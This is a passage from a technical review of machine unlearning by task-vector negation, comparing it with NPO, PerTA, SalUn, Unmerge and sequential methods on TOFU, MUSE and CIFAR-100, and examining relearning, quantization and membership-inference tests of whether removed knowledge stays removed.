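Plain negation and gradient ascent destroyed the model's ability to answer questions. NPO reduced recitation but removed almost none of the facts. PerTA is the only method here that comes reasonably close to the retrained model in all three columns.

The gradient-difference model almost exactly matched the retrained model on forget-set questions, but its replies were garbled. When asked about the half-life of a plutonium isotope, for example, it gave the right figure followed by disconnected words and punctuation. A classifier that estimates the probability that a reply is not gibberish gave its replies an average of 0.002, compared with 0.845 for the retrained model. The classifier is a weak check, since it gave plain negation's replies 0.685 even though the printed examples are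 strings of digits and sentence fragments.

The optimisation-based methods were again at a disadvantage, because Cai and colleagues trained the forget copy for MUSE at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ but report a rate of $10^{-5}$ for the other methods. NPO's weak forgetting may therefore be due to too little training. The higher rate seems to have hurt plain negation by producing a vector too large to subtract in full.

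### Image classifiers

Tang and colleagues compared negation with more rivals on image classifiers, and gave it a proper search. Their main measure is the three-part agreement with the retrained model that they also used to test the terms of Unmerge's objective. They call it the tug-of-war score:

$$\text{ToW} = (1-|a_F-a_F^*|)\,(1-|a_R-a_R^*|)\,(1-|a_T-a_T^*|).$$

Here $a$ is the edited model's accuracy and $a^*$ the retrained model's, both as fractions, on the forget set ($F$), the retain set ($R$) and test images ($T$). The score is 1 when the two models' accuracies match on all three sets, and forgetting too much or too little lowers it.

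The table shows averages over three requests, each to forget five related CIFAR-100 classes (trees, aquatic mammals or vehicles). The network was a ResNet-50 initialised with pre-trained weights. NegGrad+ is a version of gradient difference, and NegMerge keeps only the task-vector entries that have the same sign in several fine-tuned copies.

| Method | Forget accuracy (%) | Retain accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) | Tug-of-war | Seconds |
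|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.0 | 100.0 | 80.5 | 1 | – |
| Plain negation | 2.3 | 95.1 | 72.8 | 0.858 | 4 |
| NegMerge | 3.4 | 95.8 | 73.5 | 0.860 | 11 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.3 | 96.6 | 73.8 | 0.899 | 23 |
| Random relabelling | 9.2 | 99.9 | 80.3 | 0.905 | 110 |
| *SalUn* | 6.1 | 99.9 | 80.5 | 0.937 | 112 |
| Unmerge, largest-variation directions | 0.1 | 99.8 | 79.3 | 0.985 | 8 |

For plain negation, the three factors are 0.977, 0.951 and 0.923. Most of its shortfall comes from damage to other classes, and NegMerge's filter hardly helps. NegGrad+ both forgets more and retains more than plain negation. *SalUn* is harder to compare with plain negation because it leaves more of the forgotten classes recognisable but preserves the rest almost perfectly.

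Uneven tuning is a poor explanation for negation's low score. Tang and colleagues searched 28 settings for negation on the tree request, then refined $\lambda$ and tuned it again for the other requests. They selected settings by tug-of-war score, which requires a retrained model that an engineer wouldn't have. For Unmerge on the tree request, they also tried the more practical rule of choosing the smallest $\lambda$ that brought forget-set accuracy to 1 percent or less. This rule gave the best setting in five of six cases and a setting that scored 0.003 below the best in the other.

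The starting weights were a larger disadvantage. Tang and colleagues used continued fine-tuning from a network that already classified its training images almost perfectly, so the copy had little left to learn about the forget set. Because they didn't test separate fine-tuning, their results are weak evidence of how negation would perform with a suitable earlier checkpoint.

The ranking also changes with how the original network was trained. When Tang and colleagues trained it from scratch and repeated the tree request with three random seeds, plain negation averaged 0.857, compared with 0.839 for random relabelling and 0.828 for NegGrad+, though these gaps are about the size of the variation between seeds. SalUn scored 0.926 and the best version of Unmerge 0.976. On a request to forget cats and dogs from Tiny ImageNet with pre-trained weights, plain negation scored 0.789, compared with 0.844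 for SalUn, 0.888 for NegGrad+ and 0.990 for the best version of Unmerge.

Other methods that edit weights without training share part of Unmerge's lead. A projection method by Kodge, Saha and Roy (2024), which suppresses forget-set directions in the network's activations, scored 0.962 on CIFAR-100 in 8 seconds. The lead over optimisation also nearly disappears on another architecture, a small vision transformer. On the tree request, SalUn scored 0.995 and the best version of Unmerge scored 0.998, although SalUn took 14 times as long.

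### Why the rankings disagree

Differences in starting weights and learning rate probably explain the largest disagreement about plain negation. MUSE used continued fine-tuning on the news articles, and subtracting the vector had almost no effect. Cai and colleagues used separate fine-tuning at a higher learning rate, and subtracting the whole vector ruined the model.

The benchmark's own result deserves extra weight because its researchers had no task-vector method to promote. However, they didn't test separate fine-tuning, the form of negation that Cai and colleagues used on TOFU.

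Changing $\lambda$ alone can reverse a ranking of methods. On TOFU's 10 percent task, negation retained less than NPO with a retention term at full strength, but twice as much at half strength. Wuerkaixi and colleagues compared methods at roughly equal forgetting on four TOFU authors and found that negation and NPO with a retention term preserved the same utility. Their comparison is probably a better guide to small requests than comparisons at one fixed strength.

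Utility on TOFU also covers facts from pre-training, so plain negation can match NPO on utility but still do worse on extraction strength for the retained authors.

On Tiny ImageNet, *SalUn* beats plain negation on the tug-of-war score but does much worse on a measure of the network's internal features. Tang and colleagues measured the distance between the features of forgotten and retained images and compared it with the distance in a retrained network. The two distances differed by about 53 percent for plain negation and about 400 percent for *SalUn*. *SalUn* trained the network to give wrong labels, but the forgotten images still formed a separate group. Plain negation also did little to correct the features, since the unedited network was already off by 45 to 70 percent.

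The methods performed similarly on privacy. Tang and colleagues ran nine membership-inference attacks after the tree request on the pre-trained network. The average gap from the retrained model was 0.073 for plain negation, 0.082 for SalUn, 0.067 for NegGrad+ and 0.078 for the version of Unmerge in the table.

### Running time

Plain negation is consistently the fastest of these methods. The table gives Cai and colleagues' times, in minutes, for the one-billion-parameter Llama model on one GPU.

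| TOFU task | Plain negation | PerTA | Gradient difference | NPO with retention term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| 5% | 2.4 | 4.4 | 5.2 | 12.4 |
| 10% | 4.8 | 6.9 | 7.3 | 23.0 |

Plain negation is about 12 times as fast as NPO on the smallest task and 5 times as fast on the largest. The ratio shrinks because the optimisation-based runs seem to include two or three minutes of work that doesn't depend on the size of the forget set. PerTA is much faster than NPO on large requests but barely faster than gradient difference, unless the engineer computes its gradients from a fifth of the data, which cuts its time on the largest task to 5.3 minutes.

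These times exclude tuning. Changing the learning rate or retention weight of an optimisation-based method requires training again, but trying another $\lambda$ does not, so negation's practical advantage may be larger than the table shows.

### Where plain negation is competitive

The case for plain negation is strongest when an earlier checkpoint exists and no retained data is available for training. Under those conditions on TOFU, it did much better than gradient ascent or NPO, which made the smaller model unusable on larger forget sets. The coefficient will probably need to be below 1, and even a few retained examples would help in choosing it.

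Subtraction is also a reasonable choice for broad skills that have little in common with what the model must keep, such as reading digits in a model used mainly to recognise objects. But the original CLIP experiments don't show that it beats a well-tuned optimisation-based method for such skills, since even a scaled-down gradient-ascent change gave a better balance between removing the target skill and keeping the others.

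When removing a large batch of facts that resemble retained facts, using a smaller coefficient does not protect the retained facts enough. If retained data is available, PerTA has given better results than NPO or gradient difference, and RMU is a serious alternative that needs no earlier checkpoint.

Plain negation is a poor choice for removing memorised material when no earlier checkpoint is available, which is usually the case for hazardous knowledge because it is spread through the pre-training data. In most of the image comparisons, negation did worse than a method with a retention term and worse than Unmerge, which uses the retain set to decide which directions to leave unchanged. Neither Cai and colleagues nor Tang and colleagues tested requests to remove hazardous knowledge, so their results on invented authors are only indirect evidence of how negation would compare with RMU on the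 task RMU was designed for.

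## Whether the knowledge stays removed, and what repeated requests do

A model can stop giving an answer while the information behind it stays in the weights, and most scores for comparing unlearning methods would not detect this. Tang and colleagues point out that an engineer asked to remove whole image classes could block those classes in the output without removing anything from the network. This mask matches a model retrained without those classes on both their accuracy score and their membership-inference measure.

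They also trained a simple linear classifier on the frozen internal features of the edited networks. It could still recover the forgotten classes after every approximate method they tested, including their own. The classifier could probably recover them to some extent from a retrained network too, because features learned from other objects help in recognising trees. The relevant measure is therefore how much better the classifier does on the edited network than on the retrained one.

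Negation can also leave information that is visible in the model's answers. In the one-weight example, after ten steps of fine-tuning followed by subtraction, the model had a 9 percent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, so anyone who reversed its answers would be right 91 percent of the time.

### Adding the vector back

Whoever holds the scaled task vector can undo the edit with one addition:

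$$(\theta - \lambda\tau) + \lambda\tau = \theta.$$

Adding the subtracted vector back to the edited model restores the original exactly, apart from rounding error, with no training and no access to the forget set. The vector therefore stores the deleted knowledge, so a developer who must erase the data has to delete the vector and the fine-tuned copy as well as the original model. Other unlearning methods have the same weakness in principle, since subtracting the edited weights from the original ones always gives a vector that reverses the edit. The only difference is that negation creates this vector as a separate step.

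If the developer fine-tuned from a public checkpoint, someone with the forget set could try to rebuild the vector. Without the same random seed and settings, their vector may be quite different from the original, as it was in Park and Cho's low-rank runs. But anyone with the forget set already has the facts, so the greater risk comes from people who have only related material.

### Brief retraining on related data

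*Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) describes an attack on unlearned models. The attacker fine-tunes the model for a limited number of steps on public articles, a fragment of the forget set, or text written by another language model, then asks it about the forgotten material.

As a control, the paper also uses the same text to fine-tune a model that never learned the forget set. That model scored 0 percent on a TOFU keyword task before and after fine-tuning. On verbatim recall of Harry Potter, its overlap with the original fell from 0.145 to 0.141. The relearning text therefore didn't supply the answers, and anything an unlearned model recovers in these tests must come largely from its own weights.

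The linear model with two weights shows why the control matters. Suppose an engineer removes both inputs, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), by returning the weights to the earlier checkpoint's (0, 0), so that nothing remains of either. Retraining on the second input alone then moves the weights to (0.6, 0.8), which raises the output for the first from 0 to 0.6. This increase comes entirely from training on the second input, which overlaps with the first, but it could be mistaken for a recovered memory.

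*Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) measures this kind of recovery in two toy settings, a classifier for points on a plane and a language model with three tokens. The researchers made each model unlearn two tasks, A and B, then retrained it only on B. Performance on A returned to 93 percent of its original level in the classifier and 73 percent in the language model. Both experiments used unlearning methods other than negation. The language model, for example, was trained on sequences with altered probabilities.

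Relearning tests of negated models are hard to find, so predictions about them rest mostly on how the edit works. A negated model gives the correct answers a low probability, which produces large gradients when someone trains it on them again. In the one-weight example, ten steps of fine-tuning produced the vector, but three steps bring the negated model back to a slightly better than even chance of the right answer. A negated model should therefore relearn the forget set quickly, whether or not any hidden knowledge survives. It would be stronger evidence of surviving knowledge if a negated model overtook a retrained one after the same few steps, particularly if the training text contained none of the answers.

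### Rounding the weights

Developers often store weights with fewer bits so that a model runs on cheaper hardware. This is called quantization, and it can undo an unlearning edit without anyone intending to. A common version rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of a step $\Delta$:

$$Q(w) = \Delta\cdot\text{Round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right),\qquad \Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}},$$

where $N$ is the number of bits and the maximum covers a group of weights. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.8. With 4 bits the step is 0.1, so an original weight of 0.412 and its edited value of 0.409 both become 0.4. With 8 bits the step is 0.00625, and the two values become 0.4125 and 0.40625. The edit to this weight therefore survives at 8 bits and disappears at 4.

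If the weights are spread evenly between the rounding points, about 97 percent of them still round to the same 4-bit value after a change of 0.003, and the other 3 percent move by 0.1. Rounding thus turns many small, coordinated changes into a few large ones scattered among the weights.

In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested how rounding a model's weights to 4 bits affects unlearning, using the MUSE news articles and books. Their six main methods were gradient ascent and NPO, each used alone and with two kinds of retention term. Models unlearned with a retention term kept an average of 21 percent of the knowledge they were supposed to lose, and this rose to 83 percent after rounding. For one version of gradient ascent on the books, the figure rose from 13 to about 89 percent.

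Zhang and colleagues attribute this to small weight changes. Unlearning runs typically use learning rates of $10^{-5}$ or less, and retention terms keep the weights near their original values. A higher learning rate makes the edit more likely to survive rounding but damages the model more, so they train only the parts of the network most relevant to the forget set. They describe the result as highly sensitive to its settings.

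The same arithmetic applies to negation, although it wasn't one of the six methods. A vector from continued fine-tuning on memorised text has small entries and should be vulnerable. Halving $\lambda$ to protect retained knowledge also halves every entry. A vector filtered to keep a few large entries might survive better than one with every entry shrunk.

Cai and colleagues quantized models edited with PerTA, which uses gradients to weight each entry of the vector. Averaged over the three TOFU tasks on Llama-3.2 1B, extraction strength on the forget set rose from 0.072 to 0.095, still far below the original model's 0.726. On the retain set it rose from 0.376 to 0.421, and log forget quality worsened from −0.69 to −1.34. One would expect these changes if rounding had undone a small part of the edit.

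This is encouraging, but the test is weak. They don't report how many bits they quantized to, and 8-bit rounding changes the weights much less than 4-bit rounding does. They also report no results for a quantized model edited by plain negation. They conclude that PerTA still outperforms the other methods after the attack, but the scores they list for those methods are the same as before quantization, so the comparison can't show whether PerTA is more robust than the others.

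### Membership tests

Someone might still be able to tell which examples a negated model once trained on. On the tree request described earlier, Tang and colleagues found that negation was about as far from retraining as the other methods. Negation did much worse when they tried to make a pre-trained network forget cats and dogs from Tiny ImageNet. Over nine attacks, the average gap from the retrained model was 0.261 for plain negation and 0.256 for NegMerge, compared with 0.177 for NegGrad+, 0.043 for SalUn and 0.009 for the best version of Unmerge.

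A large gap here can come from damage to the retained images as well as from forgotten images being easy to identify. This is because the attack's accuracy is the average of how often it recognises retained images as training data and how often it recognises forgotten images as not being training data. Negation had cut the model's accuracy on retained images from nearly 100 percent to 89.7.

Two of the nine attacks had a gap of exactly 0.500 for negation. An attacker that gives the same answer for every image has an accuracy of 0.5, so these attacks were probably almost perfect on the retrained model and no better than guessing on the negated one. This difference separates the negated model from a retrained one, but it is not evidence that the attacker can identify the deleted images.

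For text, negation left privacy leakage unchanged in the original MUSE tests. But those edits had hardly changed the models, so we can't infer from the result how much a model would leak after an effective negation.

### How repeated subtraction accumulates damage

Deletion requests keep arriving after the first edit. If an engineer handles each by negation, with task vectors $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_T$, the final model is

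$$\theta^{(T)} = \theta - \lambda\sum_{t=1}^{T}\tau_t.$$

Near a minimum of the retained loss, the damage grows with the square of the total movement. Suppose each vector alone would add $c$ to the retained loss, and let $\rho$ measure how far any two vectors overlap in the directions that matter for that loss, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical vectors. The total damage is then about

$$Tc\,\big(1+(T-1)\rho\big).$$

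Ten requests cost $10c$ with no overlap, $28c$ with an overlap of 0.2 and $100c$ if all the vectors are the same.

The vectors for similar requests almost certainly overlap to some extent. A copy fine-tuned on one TOFU author learns the answer format along with the facts. If an engineer makes ten separate vectors from the same earlier checkpoint, one for each author, and subtracts them all, the format is subtracted ten times instead of the one time it would be with a single vector trained on all ten authors.

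Making each vector from the latest edited model causes another problem. Suppose three requests all depend on the same weight, which starts at 1.17 as in the one-weight example. For each request, the engineer trains a copy for three steps and subtracts the change.

| Request | Change subtracted | Weight afterwards | Chance of the right answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.17 | 76 |
| First | 0.60 | 0.57 | 64 |
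| Second | 0.87 | −0.30 | 42 |
| Third | 1.34 | −1.64 | 16 |

Over several related requests, each subtraction is larger than the last, because the fine-tuned copy starts from a worse model and has more to relearn. Negation then starts to behave like gradient ascent. It is gentler than gradient ascent within a single request, partly because its steps get smaller.

Wuerkaixi and colleagues distinguish *accumulative decline*, the loss of utility that every request adds, from *cascading degradation*, in which earlier requests partly erase the target of a later one, so an edit of the usual strength removes too much. They measured the second effect with NPO and a retention term, not with negation. When a model unlearned five parts of TOFU one after another, the probability of the correct answers in each later part had already fallen substantially before that part was unlearned. For a similar amount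 of forgetting, successive requests also reduced utility more than the same requests made separately to the original model, and the difference grew over the sequence.

Negation can also partly remove a text before anyone requests its removal. When Li and colleagues subtracted the first Harry Potter novel, the model lost much of its overlap with the sequel too.

An engineer could avoid much of the accumulation by keeping the original model and computing one joint vector for all the requests so far. But that requires keeping the data from every request, which may violate those requests. Wuerkaixi and colleagues assume that data from other requests is unavailable during each edit.

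### Adapting the vector to earlier edits

Their method, Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation (ALKN), still subtracts a scaled weight difference for each request but changes the fine-tuning in three ways.

The first change deals with partly forgotten data. Before training the copy, the method takes the current model's probability $\pi$ for each correct token and calculates

$$\tilde y = \sigma\big(s(\pi - 1)\big),$$

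where $\sigma$ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and $s$ is a constant. The training loss for each token is the ordinary loss multiplied by $\tilde y$. With $s = 5$, for example, a token the model is sure of gets a weight of 0.5, one with a probability of one half gets about 0.08, and one the model has almost completely forgotten gets less than 0.01. The copy therefore spends little effort relearning what earlier edits have removed, and the subtraction does less extra damage.

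The second change is the trainable gradient mask, which encourages different requests to use different weights and so reduces the overlap between their vectors. The third is a lower learning rate for weights that earlier requests used.

Wuerkaixi and colleagues report that ALKN kept over 95 percent of the model's utility after sufficient unlearning, while some baselines lost all of it. They measured utility on a new test corpus that covers pre-training knowledge on many topics. This test is broad but lenient, since even plain negation largely preserved such knowledge in the TOFU tests of Cai and colleagues.

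### Removing books one at a time

Dou and colleagues designed Stable Sequential Unlearning (SSU) for copyright claims that arrive over time. At each step it takes the model left by the previous one and removes one more book:

1. Fine-tune a copy on a weighted sum of two losses. One is the ordinary loss on the book. The other trains the copy to continue each passage with text that belongs to a different passage.
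2. During this training, update only the weights whose gradient on that combined loss is at least a threshold $\gamma$, and leave the rest unchanged.
3. Subtract the whole weight change, with $\lambda = 1$.

The mask in the second step is meant to limit how far the model drifts over many requests. It uses no retain set, so the method is easy to apply, but the mask doesn't account for whether a weight matters for other books. A weight that helps the model write any Victorian dialogue could have a large gradient on a Sherlock Holmes story, and the method would then change it.

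They removed ten books, one after another, from Llama-3.1-8B. With Mistral-7B they stopped at six because many of the methods they were comparing had collapsed by then. After each removal, they gave the model 100 tokens from a book and measured how much its continuation overlapped with the next 100. They did this for the book just removed, all the books removed earlier, and 200 passages from 100 books that the model was supposed to keep. They also ran general tests of knowledge and conversation.

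The separate score for earlier books is useful because a later edit might restore the model's knowledge of one of them. The score for the other books is needed because low overlap alone could mean that the model has become worse at writing fiction.

Dou and colleagues report that SSU balanced removal and general ability better than the existing methods they tried, consistently beat NPO, and avoided collapse. They found that the mismatched passages and the mask played distinct roles. Instructions not to reproduce copyrighted text and a filter that blocks word sequences from the books did not adequately reduce the copying. Since SSU changes both the training loss and the set of weights it updates, its success doesn't show that plain negation would keep working over ten requests.

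### Training a model so that subtraction is exact

Subtracting a task vector would give exactly the retrained model if training on several datasets simply added up one weight change for each. Ordinary joint training doesn't work that way, but a developer can choose a procedure that does. Kuo, Setlur and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale*, fine-tune a separate copy of the pre-trained model for each user or document and then add up the changes:

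$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \sum_{c=1}^{T}\tau_c.$$

Subtracting $\tau_u$ leaves exactly the model that the same procedure would have produced without user $u$'s data. Damage can't accumulate over repeated requests, because ten deletions, in any order, leave the model built from everyone else's data.

Storing thousands of vectors would take too much space, so the developer keeps only their sum and recreates $\tau_u$ when a request arrives. That requires repeating the original run exactly, with the same random seed, low-level operations, software, and hardware. The developer must also still have the user's data, so a company that has already deleted the files can no longer remove their influence this way.

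A model merged this way from hundreds of separate copies is less accurate than one trained on all the data together. Earlier methods recover some of the lost accuracy by storing a mask for each task that selects which entries of the merged vector to use. But they calculate the masks from the merged model. Removing one user changes that model, so the developer has to retrain every remaining copy to rebuild the masks.

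Kuo and colleagues avoid this with SIFT-Masks. Before any training, they choose a random sign for each weight. If a training step gives an entry in any copy's task vector the wrong sign, the method sets that entry to zero. Each user's mask then marks the nonzero entries in that user's vector. The mask depends only on the user's own data and the random signs, so deleting one user doesn't affect anyone else's mask.

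The researchers merged up to 2,500 models, with between 700 million and 1.5 billion weights each, and improved accuracy by 5 to 80 percent over simple merging. On a set of tweets from 500 users, the method matched the accuracy of joint training, and removing all 500 users took about 250 times less compute than retraining a joint model. That factor makes sense if the users leave one at a time, because retraining on everyone who remains after each removal takes 499 + 498 + … single-user training runs, or about 125,000 in total, while the merged model needs only 500.

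However, the masks take up a lot of space. Each uses one bit per weight, while the weight itself uses 32, so 500 masks need nearly 16 times as much storage as the model. With 2,500 users, the masks need about 78 times as much.

The guarantee covers only the new model. Anyone who saved the merged model before the deletion can subtract the new model from it to get $\tau_u$, the weight change learned from the deleted user's data. The method also leaves in place any fact that another user's data contains. And it can't remove what the model learned in pre-training, because the pre-trained weights were not built as a sum of separate parts.
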